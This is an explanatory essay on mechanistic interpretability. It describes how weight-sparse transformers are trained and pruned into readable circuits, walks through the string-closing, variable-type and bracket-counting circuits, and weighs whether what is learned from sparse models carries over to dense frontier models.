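# What sparse and modular neural networks can tell us about dense frontier models

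## Dense, sparse and modular networks, and what it means to compute the same way

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are learned in training rather than written by hand. A large language model has billions of weights, and its makers can inspect every one and still have little idea why the model gave a particular answer. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by working backwards from the weights to the steps the network carries out.

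Frontier models, the most capable models available, are dense, which means that almost all their weights are nonzero. A single neuron may connect to thousands of others. Some researchers have tried training networks with simpler wiring instead. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), most of the models' weights are zero, so each neuron has a few dozen connections at most, and people can trace parts of the models down to individual connections. However, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. Much of the interest in readable networks therefore depends on what researchers can learn from them about dense ones.

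### The parts of a transformer

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, and a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing and all the layers communicate through it. The individual numbers in the stream are called residual channels.

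Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each layer contains several heads, and each head multiplies the stream by weights to compute a query, a key and a value at every position. The head then multiplies the query at the current position with the key at each earlier position to determine how much of that position's value to take. Suppose a model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A head can do this if the query at the end of the string matches the key at the opening mark, and the value there encodes whether the mark was single or double.

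MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual channels, passes it through a nonlinear function, and writes the result back to the stream through another set of weights. The simplest such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the stream halfway through a 50-layer transformer has to carry information from 100 neurons per dimension in the earlier layers to another 100 per dimension in the later layers.

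A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and edges that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. The size of a node varies from study to study. Some earlier studies used whole attention heads, while Gao and colleagues use single neurons and channels as nodes and single nonzero weights as edges. Researchers can test the claim by checking whether the behaviour survives when they switch off everything outside the circuit and fails when they switch off the circuit itself.

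### Superposition

Most neurons in large language models respond to several things with no obvious connection, which makes a dense model harder to interpret than it would be if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Researchers usually suspect that superposition is the cause. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in activation space. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by letting these directions overlap.

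Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Place their directions 120 degrees apart, each with length 1:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature C: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two feature directions is cos 120°, or −0.5. To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only A is active, at strength 1, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, since B and C are inactive and should read zero. A ReLU sets both to zero, which recovers the input exactly.

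When A and B are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the ReLU both features come back at half strength. When all three are active, the directions cancel and the stored vector is zero, so all three features are lost. The scheme is useful only when features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs. That rises to half of all inputs if each is active half the time.

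*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training finds such arrangements without help in very small networks. Each network compressed a list of synthetic features x into fewer dimensions, then reconstructed the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where each column of W is one feature's direction and b is an adjustable offset. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. For three features of equal importance and equal rarity, the best arrangement is the triangle above. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it could not remove the interference.

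Elhage and colleagues hypothesised from this that the networks people use are noisy simulations of much bigger, sparser ones in which every feature has its own neuron. They said it was very unclear how far results from toy models carry over to real networks. Gao and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesised cause of unreadable neurons, though *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats superposition as an established fact about standard transformers.

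If the hypothesis holds, single weights in a dense model mean very little. A neuron that reads along A's direction also picks up −0.5 of B and −0.5 of C, so its weights mix connections that matter with interference that some later step filters out, and we can't separate the two by examining one weight. The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a trained model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Gao and colleagues worry that circuits built from such lists partly reflect the method's own abstractions, which is one reason to impose sparsity during training instead.

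### What "sparse" can mean

Leo Gao, first author on the weight-sparse paper, distinguished three kinds of sparsity in a short forum post. Activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means most weights are zero.

A sparse autoencoder may describe each input with a handful of features and still leave the connections among them too tangled to follow. Weight sparsity does make circuits sparse, provided that the network's neurons and residual channels are counted as its features. But Gao and colleagues found that on their harder tasks a concept was often still spread over several nodes, which also had other functions. Weight sparsity therefore guarantees few connections, but not that each one joins two cleanly represented concepts.

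There are other ways to get circuit sparsity. Gao mentions Jacobian sparse autoencoders, which add pressure for sparse interactions between the features they learn. The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* builds a replacement for parts of a model in which two features either connect or do not, with no threshold to choose. Gao regards training new models from scratch as an unfortunate side effect of his method. He wanted sparse interactions, and zeroing weights was the most direct way to guarantee them.

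In a mixture-of-experts model, an MLP layer consists of several separate blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. With eight experts and two in use per token, three quarters of the expert weights are unused for any given token. Gao and colleagues still class these models as weight-dense, because the unused weights are not zero and the next token may use them. Using an expert for only some tokens doesn't make its neurons easier to interpret.

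In a locality-trained model, another kind of constrained network, every neuron has a position in space and training penalises long connections. In *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), the penalty is each connection's length times the absolute value of its weight, summed over the whole network.

In a modular model, training pushes the neurons to split into groups with few connections between groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) offers two ways to encourage this in simple networks, a penalty during training and specially chosen starting weights, and reports little loss of accuracy.

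### Behaviour, algorithm, implementation

Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on the level at which we compare them. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for studying any system that processes information, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level covers the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the representations and processes that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that implement them. The corresponding levels for comparing two networks are behaviour (their outputs), algorithm (their intermediate variables and steps) and implementation (the components that carry out those steps). Behaviour is a little narrower than Marr's computational level because it includes what a system does, mistakes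 included, but not what it ought to do.

Suppose two people multiply 13 by 24. The first uses long multiplication, adding 13 × 4 = 52 and 13 × 20 = 260 to get 312. The second repeatedly halves 13, dropping remainders, and doubles 24 alongside it, which gives the pairs (13, 24), (6, 48), (3, 96) and (1, 192). She then adds the right-hand numbers from the pairs whose left-hand number is odd, and 24 + 96 + 192 is also 312. The behaviour is the same but the algorithms are different, because the second method does not produce 52 or 260 at any step. Someone who does long multiplication on an abacus uses the first person's algorithm but a different implementation.

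Transformers supply a very pure case of the difference between algorithm and implementation. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour at all. Almost every number in those matrices is now different, and the computation is the same. (Do this to a weight-sparse model and the zeros will generally vanish, so sparsity singles out one set of channels as the natural one to read.)

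*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats each level as a set of possible states, with a many-to-one map from implementation to algorithm and another from algorithm to behaviour. Two systems with the same implementation must therefore share an algorithm, and two with the same algorithm must share their behaviour. But the same behaviour can come from different algorithms, and the same algorithm can have different implementations.

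Choosing the maps is hard because whether two networks match depends on the level of detail. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accepts that a complete record of a network's operations proves its output, but considers it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Hardly any two networks match at that level of detail, while all networks that multiply correctly match if the description is just "it multiplies". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement about whether separately trained networks converge to researchers comparing models without fixing the level of abstraction. A claim that two networks share an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the variables and steps they share.

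### From the same answers to the same algorithm

High accuracy is weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) illustrates this with the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. One can sort the list and check it, or count and look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva wrote six such procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, hard-coded each as a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models scored at least 96%.

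They then compared the models' internal activations. Their score, congruity, is high when a linear map relates two models' activations about as well as it relates a model's activations to those of its variants that use the same procedure. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting procedures averaged 0.01. The models therefore differed internally in ways that their accuracy did not show. However, these models ran known, hand-written algorithms, which trained networks do not.

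Researchers usually study a trained network by proposing an algorithm and checking whether the network's activations align with it. Sun and Toneva consider good alignment necessary but not sufficient, because the network may fit the proposed algorithm without really working that way. They also cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that the relation between circuits and algorithms is many-to-many, so one circuit can support more than one algorithmic interpretation. This is compatible with the many-to-one maps above, which apply once someone has decided how to group the parts.

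Matching behaviour also shows only that systems agree on the inputs someone tested. Ku and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. A test using only thirty-letter lists would have made it look like a competent counter. The practical reason to care which algorithm a system uses is that knowing it helps to predict the system's answers on untested inputs.

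Readable networks pose a further difficulty because they are deliberately trained differently from dense ones. Many settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well. Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture or the training makes a network more likely to learn some of these settings than others, and a constraint such as weight sparsity is a strong one. Marr (1976) argued in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* that the choice of algorithm depends on the available machinery as well as on the problem. For example, halving and doubling is an odd way to multiply on paper in decimal but a natural one in binary hardware, where doubling only means shifting the digits one place. A network limited to very few connections might likewise learn a method that would offer a dense network no advantage.

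Liu and colleagues give an example of such a bias. They trained a network to compute two unrelated formulas at once, one using only the second and fourth of its four inputs and the other only the first and third. Under the locality penalty, the network split into two separate modules, one per formula, with slightly higher error (0.0074, against 0.0058 without the penalty). The split clearly reflects the structure of the task, but we cannot tell from the penalised network whether the unpenalised one also keeps the two calculations separate.

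The same gap exists between weight-sparse and dense language models, where matching behaviour does not by itself show that two networks share an algorithm. Gao and colleagues leave the question open, writing that it would be valuable to gain confidence that sparse circuits are "mechanistically analogous" to dense ones. As some evidence that they are, they observe that the tokens their sparse models have difficulty predicting are largely the same ones that are hard for dense models. This is a closer match than similar overall accuracy, but it still compares only the models' behaviour.

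## How a weight-sparse transformer is trained and its circuits extracted

Comparing the algorithms that sparse and dense models use requires a description of what the sparse model does internally. To get one, Gao and colleagues first train the weight-sparse model. Then, for each small task, they delete as much of the model as they can while it still gets the task right. What remains is the circuit for that task. OpenAI released their paper in November 2025, and ICML, a machine learning conference, lists it for 2026.

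### Training with most weights at zero

The architecture is close to that of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most of the experiments use eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and texts of up to 256 tokens. The training data is Python code that two versions of GPT-4 generated. About 10 billion tokens are simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to the full range of Python. Gao and colleagues included the simple code hoping that interesting circuits would appear in smaller models.

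At each step, as in ordinary training, an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the model's prediction error. The only addition is that the researchers then set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix, in absolute value, to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, and the rule also covers the token embeddings and the biases (constant offsets that a layer adds).

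Suppose a matrix has the entries 0.90, −0.41, 0.12 and 0.03, and only two can be nonzero. Training keeps the two largest in magnitude, leaving 0.90, −0.41, 0 and 0. A zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still computes an update for every entry. If an update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving entry, it is kept and the other is set to zero. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

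The model starts out dense. The number of weights it may keep, L0, then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also scale the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by 1/√L0, so a hundredfold cut in L0 makes the updates ten times larger. Without this adjustment, lowering L0 gradually brought no benefit.

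Another rule keeps at least four nonzero weights on every neuron and attention channel, so that fewer of them stop contributing anything. The researchers aren't sure they would use it again. It slightly worsens the model's predictions, and it may keep some useless neurons active, which would make a random sample of neurons look less meaningful than it should.

In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and the largest has about 1.9 billion parameters including the zeros.

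The models also have mild activation sparsity. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes an intermediate value or writes back, it keeps only the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero. This limit doesn't apply to the stream itself. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse.

Gao and colleagues made two other changes to keep the sparse weights readable. They replaced GPT-2's normalisation step, which subtracts an average and so turns zeros into other numbers, with one that only rescales. They also added a dense table with a score for every pair of current and next tokens, so that the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the total number of nonzero weights allowed in the smaller models. Because the table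 uses only the latest token, it can't solve a task whose answer depends on an earlier one.

### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the right quotation mark. In another, it has to continue a `for` loop with `in` or a `while` loop with a colon. In a third, it has to choose whether a program should open a file for reading or writing, given the file's name. The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers.

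The nodes of a circuit are individual neurons and channels, and a residual channel counts as a separate node at each point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, the researchers attach an on-off switch, or mask, to every node. Each node i gets an adjustable number τᵢ between −1 and 1, and the step function H(τᵢ) is 1 when τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. If xᵢ is the node's normal activation and x̄ᵢ is its average over the training data, the masked model uses

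x̃ᵢ = H(τᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ)) · x̄ᵢ

Mean ablation switches a node off by fixing its output at its average, so the node carries no information about the current prompt. Setting the output to zero would also remove this information, but later layers may rely on the output being close to its usual value, so the model could fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

Gao and colleagues also tried activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its activation on the other prompt of the pair. Good scores were easier to get this way, but the circuits were incomplete. Suppose both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, but one defines the variable as a set and the other as a string. The nodes that carry the name have similar activations on both prompts, so swapping those activations changes little and the nodes look unnecessary. Mean ablation removes the name, which shows that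 the model depends on it.

The masks have to satisfy two demands at once, namely good answers and few nodes. Pruning therefore minimises

L(τ) = L_task(τ) + λ · Σᵢ H(τᵢ)

The first term is the task loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the masked model assigns to the correct token. The sum counts the nodes still switched on, and λ is the penalty for each one. The researchers start their search for a good λ at 0.0001. At that value, a node is worth keeping only if deleting it would raise the task loss by more than 0.0001.

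Minimising this by the usual methods runs into a difficulty. Training a network relies on gradients, which measure how much the loss changes when a number changes slightly. Moving τᵢ from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the switch on and changes nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no hint about which nodes to drop. The remedy is a surrogate gradient. The model runs with real on-off switches, but when the training procedure computes gradients it pretends that each switch is a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

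dH/dτ ≈ s(τ/T) · (1 − s(τ/T)) / T

Here s is the sigmoid and T controls how gradual the curve is. With T at 1, its initial setting in the search, the slope is 0.25 at τ = 0 and about 0.20 at τ = 1 or −1. Every node therefore keeps receiving a gradient, and a node that is off can turn back on if restoring it would help enough. The gradient is only approximate, but at every level of task loss, the learned masks gave far smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

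After training the masks, the researchers search for the smallest number of nodes that meets a target task loss, normally 0.15. That loss corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the correct token across prompts. Assigning 50% to each of the two answers would give a loss of 0.69.

Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so the researchers also fit a scale and an offset to the final scores. They say it is unclear whether this correction is principled in general. Because pruning is sensitive to its settings, they repeat it 256 times for each combination of model and task, using an automated search to choose the settings.

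The same switches apply to every prompt and token position. Leo Gao therefore describes the circuits as global, meaning that one circuit has to explain the model's answers across a whole task. Fitting a separate explanation to each prompt would be much easier.

### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that predict Python about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the resulting circuits in the sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in the dense model at any given task loss.

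Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measure circuit size. They prune nodes but count edges. If 30 residual channels feed 10 neurons, a dense matrix contributes 300 edges, even if most of them hardly matter, while a matrix with only a tenth of its weights nonzero contributes about 30. Two circuits with the same number of nodes can therefore differ greatly in size. The researchers say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. The 16-fold figure is good evidence that a person has far fewer connections to read in the sparse model, but it doesn't show that the sparse model solves the tasks in 16 times fewer steps.

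Meeting the target loss shows that a circuit is sufficient for the task, at least when every other node outputs its average. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, the researchers ablated only its nodes, and the model's performance on the task collapsed. The model therefore has no complete spare mechanism elsewhere that does the task equally well. The circuit may still work differently inside the full model than it does in isolation, and a replication titled *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that it does.

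In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. For example, 1.9 million nonzero weights are about a quarter of the weights in a model with 7.4 million parameters, but only a thousandth in a model with 1.9 billion. The wider model has fewer connections per neuron but many more possible places for them. It can also represent anything the narrower one can, by leaving the extra neurons unused.

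More training data does not have the same double benefit. It improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

Circuit size is also an incomplete measure of readability. A node is easier to explain if all that matters is whether it is on or off. Gao and colleagues tested this by forcing each node in a circuit to take one of two values and measuring how much performance fell. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance. Circuits, by contrast, get smaller as models get sparser, so making a model sparser may leave fewer connections to trace but make some nodes harder to describe.

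### Closing a string

The researchers examined three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. They removed some nodes that pruning had missed and tested their descriptions of the remaining ones by changing activations. The simplest circuit, which closes strings, has 12 nodes and 9 edges, while the average circuit in the models they compared has hundreds or thousands of edges before any tidying by hand.

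Suppose the model has read `print("circuits` and must choose between `")` and `')`. The task covers only strings that open directly after a bracket, because the tokeniser always treats `("` and `('` as single tokens. Gao and colleagues describe the mechanism in enough detail to follow it from start to finish:

1. The opening token's embedding puts its information into the residual stream. OpenAI's summary explains that one channel encodes double quotes and another encodes single quotes. These are channels 205 and 207.
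2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer, one for each kind of quote, turn this into two more useful signals. Channel 985 becomes positive for either kind, so it marks where a string opened. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. The query at the last token is a constant positive number, so the head gives most of its attention to the position with the large key, which is the opening quote.
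4. The head copies the quote's type to the last position, where it appears in channel 83. The model's final matrix converts a positive value there into a preference for `")` and a negative value into a preference for `')`.

The third step works because attention exaggerates differences between scores. The head raises e to the power of each position's query-key score and divides each result by their sum. If the opening quote scores 8 and each of 50 other tokens scores 0, the quote gets 2,981/(2,981 + 50), or about 98% of the attention, so the words inside the string make almost no difference.

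This description involves five residual channels, two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel. These nine items make twelve nodes because three of them count twice. Channels 460 and 985 each count once where the MLP writes to them and once where the attention head reads them, and the query-key channel counts once as a query and once as a key. Of the nine edges, six are in the MLP layer. The other three connect channel 985 to the key, channel 460 to the value, and the value to channel 83.

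The circuit is an algorithm rather than a list of important parts because it separates finding the quote from identifying its type. From this separation, we can predict that reversing channel 460 at the opening quote should make the model close the string with the wrong mark, while removing the signal in channel 985 should prevent the head from finding the quote.

The account simplifies the query by treating it as constant. To check this, the researchers fixed the query at one value across all the training data, which raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token. Removing the query entirely raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant preserves about 82% of what the query contributes. The rest presumably depends on the input in ways that matter for other text.

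They also looked at how the nodes behave outside the task. Across ordinary Python code, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. This strongly supports their interpretation of that node, but they chose it as a good example and say that some of the other nodes have less consistent meanings. They also trained a second sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps called bridges between the two. This sparse model developed a circuit that looks broadly similar to the first one's.

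### Tracking the type of a variable

A second circuit predicts which token follows a variable that the program defined many lines earlier. The program contains either `current = set()` or `current = ""`. When `current` appears again, the next token should be `.add` if the variable is a set and `+=` if it is a string.

The model can't solve this just by attending to the earlier `current`. A transformer processes each token without access to later ones, so the representation of that name can't include what follows the equals sign. The token after the equals sign, `set()` or `""`, indicates the type, but nothing in that token identifies its variable.

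The circuit solves this problem with two attention heads. The first, in layer 4, attends to recent tokens and copies the name `current` into the position of `set()` or `""`, so that position holds both the name and the type. When the variable appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query and finds the position whose key contains the same name. It copies the type from there to the later position, which lets the model choose between `.add` and `+=`.

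The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels. Gao and colleagues are less certain of this account than of the string-closing one. They say they "believe" the model uses this algorithm, and their diagram is only a rough outline. They have a version of the task with varying variable names, but they traced this circuit by hand on a simpler version, where the variable is always called `current`. The circuit is therefore good evidence of how the model looks up `current`, but it doesn't show that the model would look up other names through the same channels.

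OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* makes this model's weights public, so other researchers can check the account directly. The model has about 0.4 billion parameters, including those that are zero.

### Reading a model without choosing a task first

Pruning can only find a circuit for a task that researchers have already defined. This seriously limits its use for discovering what a model does, since the model's most important behaviours may be ones that nobody thought to test. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse models will eventually let researchers start from a node instead, work out what it represents, and follow its edges to see what it does.

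This is more practical when there are fewer edges to follow. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, a single MLP neuron reads from and writes to every channel, which makes 4,096 edges. In the string-closing circuit, the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A person could inspect all 41, and the researchers are optimistic that they could have understood this circuit without the task. They would still have had to work out that the other 32 edges are unrelated to closing strings, and many of those edges lead to nodes with further edges.

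The seven channels of the variable-type circuit have 100 edges connecting them to the rest of the model, and the researchers say the circuit may be difficult to understand without task data. They are more pessimistic about a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose six channels have 283 such edges. Both circuits carry out some of the simplest behaviours the researchers could find, so the method still depends heavily on having a task to narrow the search.

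A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether a single nonzero weight can be explained on its own, without reference to any particular task. Zero weights connect nothing, so they need no explanation. The paper applies the same procedure to Gao and colleagues' Python model, to a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and to Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed its tests, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones.

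This suggests that many connections in sparse models have a meaning outside the circuits that pruning finds, which is encouraging for interpreting these models without first choosing a task. But explaining weights one at a time does not yet give an algorithm. The nine edges that close a string make sense together because they form a path from the opening quote to the closing one, and someone reading the weights individually would still have to find that path. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* also points out that the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each.

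## The view that sparse and dense networks share circuit patterns

Gao and colleagues don't expect their method to produce a readable frontier model, because weight-sparse networks are too inefficient. We could still learn about frontier models from their small readable ones if sparse and dense networks solve problems in similar ways. Gao and colleagues find it plausible that they do, and that transformers learn "universal circuit motifs" that appear in both sparse and dense models at every scale.

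A motif is a pattern that recurs across many circuits. For example, if we ignore which channels it uses, the circuit that tracks a variable's type is a general method for storing and retrieving a labelled item. A dense model might use the same method to track people's professions, with different heads and with each name spread over hundreds of channels. The conjecture is therefore that sparse and dense models share algorithms, or parts of algorithms, even if their nodes and edges don't match.

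The superposition hypothesis makes the conjecture more plausible. If a dense model approximates a much larger sparse network, training a sparse network might reveal the computation that the dense one compresses. Both kinds of model also have attention and MLP layers and learn to predict the same text, so they face many of the same limits. However, many sparse networks could fit the same text, and the one sparse training finds may not be the one the dense model approximates.

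### The proposed series of readable models

Gao and colleagues propose building a series of readable models, up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They call these "model organisms", after the species that biologists study to learn about others. Researchers would identify the motifs in these models and then look for the same ones in frontier models. OpenAI says the aim is to list the motifs behind more complex reasoning, to help researchers target their investigations of frontier models. It warns that the approach is not guaranteed to extend to more capable systems.

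Leo Gao has given two further reasons for the programme. In his forum post announcing the paper, he wrote that fully interpreting even a GPT-3-level model could greatly help researchers develop a general theory of cognition. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, he argued that motifs found in small models could make the methods themselves more efficient. Researchers would learn a lot about how to build a readable GPT-2 from a readable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, so he thinks a method that can't scale to frontier models could still be critical. Weight-sparse training also lets researchers begin with few assumptions about what they will find. He guessed that they could extend his team's techniques to existing models. In a comment below the post, he said these views were his own and not necessarily his team's.

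Another commenter thought fully understanding capable models was impossible, because they absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Recurring motifs would ease this problem, since one description could cover many circuits, but knowing how a model looks up labelled items doesn't tell us which items it has stored.

The choice of tasks may also bias which motifs researchers find. Researchers traced circuits by hand only for tasks that looked simple, and Gao concedes that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the extracted circuits. A catalogue that starts from these circuits may mostly contain the motifs that are easiest to interpret, which may not be the ones that matter most in a frontier model.

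### The universality hypothesis

The conjecture extends an idea that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed for image-recognition networks. The paper made three deliberately speculative claims. The first two were that networks consist of understandable features, and that weights connect these features into understandable circuits. The third, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

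Olah and colleagues borrowed the term "circuit motif" from biology, where it means a recurring pattern in complex networks, such as those that regulate genes. One of their examples was a dog-head detector that combines separate cases, so it responds whichever way the dog is facing. They suspected that studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying individual circuits, because understanding one motif helps with every network that contains it.

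"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports some of the same low-level features in several networks with different designs, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Some neurons detected curves, and others detected boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas. Some of these features also appeared in networks trained on a different set of images. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal and leaves open whether such features are the exception or the rule.

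They also described what better evidence would look like. Two neurons can have highly correlated activations and still represent different things. For example, a detector for fur texture will often be active on the same images as a detector for a dog's body. To show that two networks share a circuit, researchers would have to identify the same features across several layers of each network and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

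Olah and colleagues thought that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons transfer between models and others don't. Researchers still dispute whether separately trained networks converge, even when all of them are dense. The sparse-dense conjecture is a stronger claim, because training that forces most weights to zero could change which circuits form.

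### Which tokens are hard to predict

As preliminary evidence for shared motifs, Gao and colleagues note that sparse and dense models tend to have high loss on the same tokens. A sparse and a dense model's losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. The correlations are 0.93 and 0.94 respectively, according to a listener's notes on a talk by Gao.

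This suggests that sparsity has little effect on which tokens a model predicts well, at least between models of similar ability. The correlation is weak evidence that the models use the same circuits, because much of it could come from some tokens being easier to predict than others. In Python, the token after `for i` is almost always `in`, while the name of a new variable is often nearly arbitrary, so any competent model will have a low loss on `in` and a high loss on the variable name.

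Suppose each model's loss on a token is the sum of the token's inherent difficulty and an error specific to that model. If these errors are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the two models' losses equals the share of the variance that comes from inherent difficulty. A correlation of 0.93 could therefore arise with 93% of the variance coming from the text and none from errors the two models share. A more informative comparison would subtract the average loss of several unrelated models on each token, then check whether the remaining losses of the sparse and dense models are still correlated.

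### Counting brackets

The third circuit that Gao and colleagues traced by hand is better evidence, because it led them to a specific failure they could look for in dense models. The task is to close a Python list. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs `]`, while a nested list such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4` needs `]]`, which the model can predict as a single token. The model therefore needs some measure of how deeply the list is nested.

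The embedding of an open bracket writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 adds these together into one value channel, which is active at every open bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so its query-key scores are also almost zero, and each of the n tokens gets an equal share of attention, 1/n. If the bracket signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and there are b open brackets, the head's output is

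b/n

The head writes this average to residual channel 1249, where a larger value indicates deeper nesting.

A second head, in layer 4, uses channel 1249 as its query and turns the average into a yes-or-no signal. It relies on an attention sink, a learned term that draws attention away from the real tokens but adds nothing to the output. When the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. When the average is high, the real tokens outweigh the sink and the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, which leads the model to predict `]]`.

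Attention makes this switch sharp. Suppose the real tokens' combined score is 100 times the average, and the sink's score is always 15. At an average of 0.20, the tokens score 20 and get 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 99% of the attention. At an average of 0.10, they score 10 and get less than 1%. The threshold is 0.15, where the two scores are equal.

Gao and colleagues say they are "reasonably confident" in this account. Their simplified diagram has seven nodes and four edges, but it omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7. Layer 3 appears mostly to amplify the count that layer 2 has already written to channel 1249. When the researchers replaced layer 3's contribution with a multiple of layer 2's, the model's loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution entirely.

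### Two predicted failures

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the number of other tokens. With the illustrative threshold of 0.15, the circuit should fail in two ways:

- **Dilution.** A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.20, so the model recognises it. With the same 2 brackets in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, and the model closes the list as if it were flat.
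- **Distraction.** A flat list with 1 open bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.10, which is correctly below the threshold. If one of the other tokens is replaced by a stray open bracket before the list, the average rises to 0.20 and the model wrongly predicts `]]`.

Gao and colleagues found both failures in the sparse model. For distraction, they put unmatched brackets in a code comment before a flat list, and the model predicted `]]`. For dilution, they made nested lists longer. They plotted the probability of the correct answer alongside the activation of channel 1249 for lists of up to about 70 elements, and the model's errors followed the decline in activation. They tested dilution on the whole, unpruned model, so the explanation predicted this failure in the full model as well as in the extracted circuit. This matters because the replication mentioned earlier raised doubts about whether such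 circuits reflect the sparse model's own computation.

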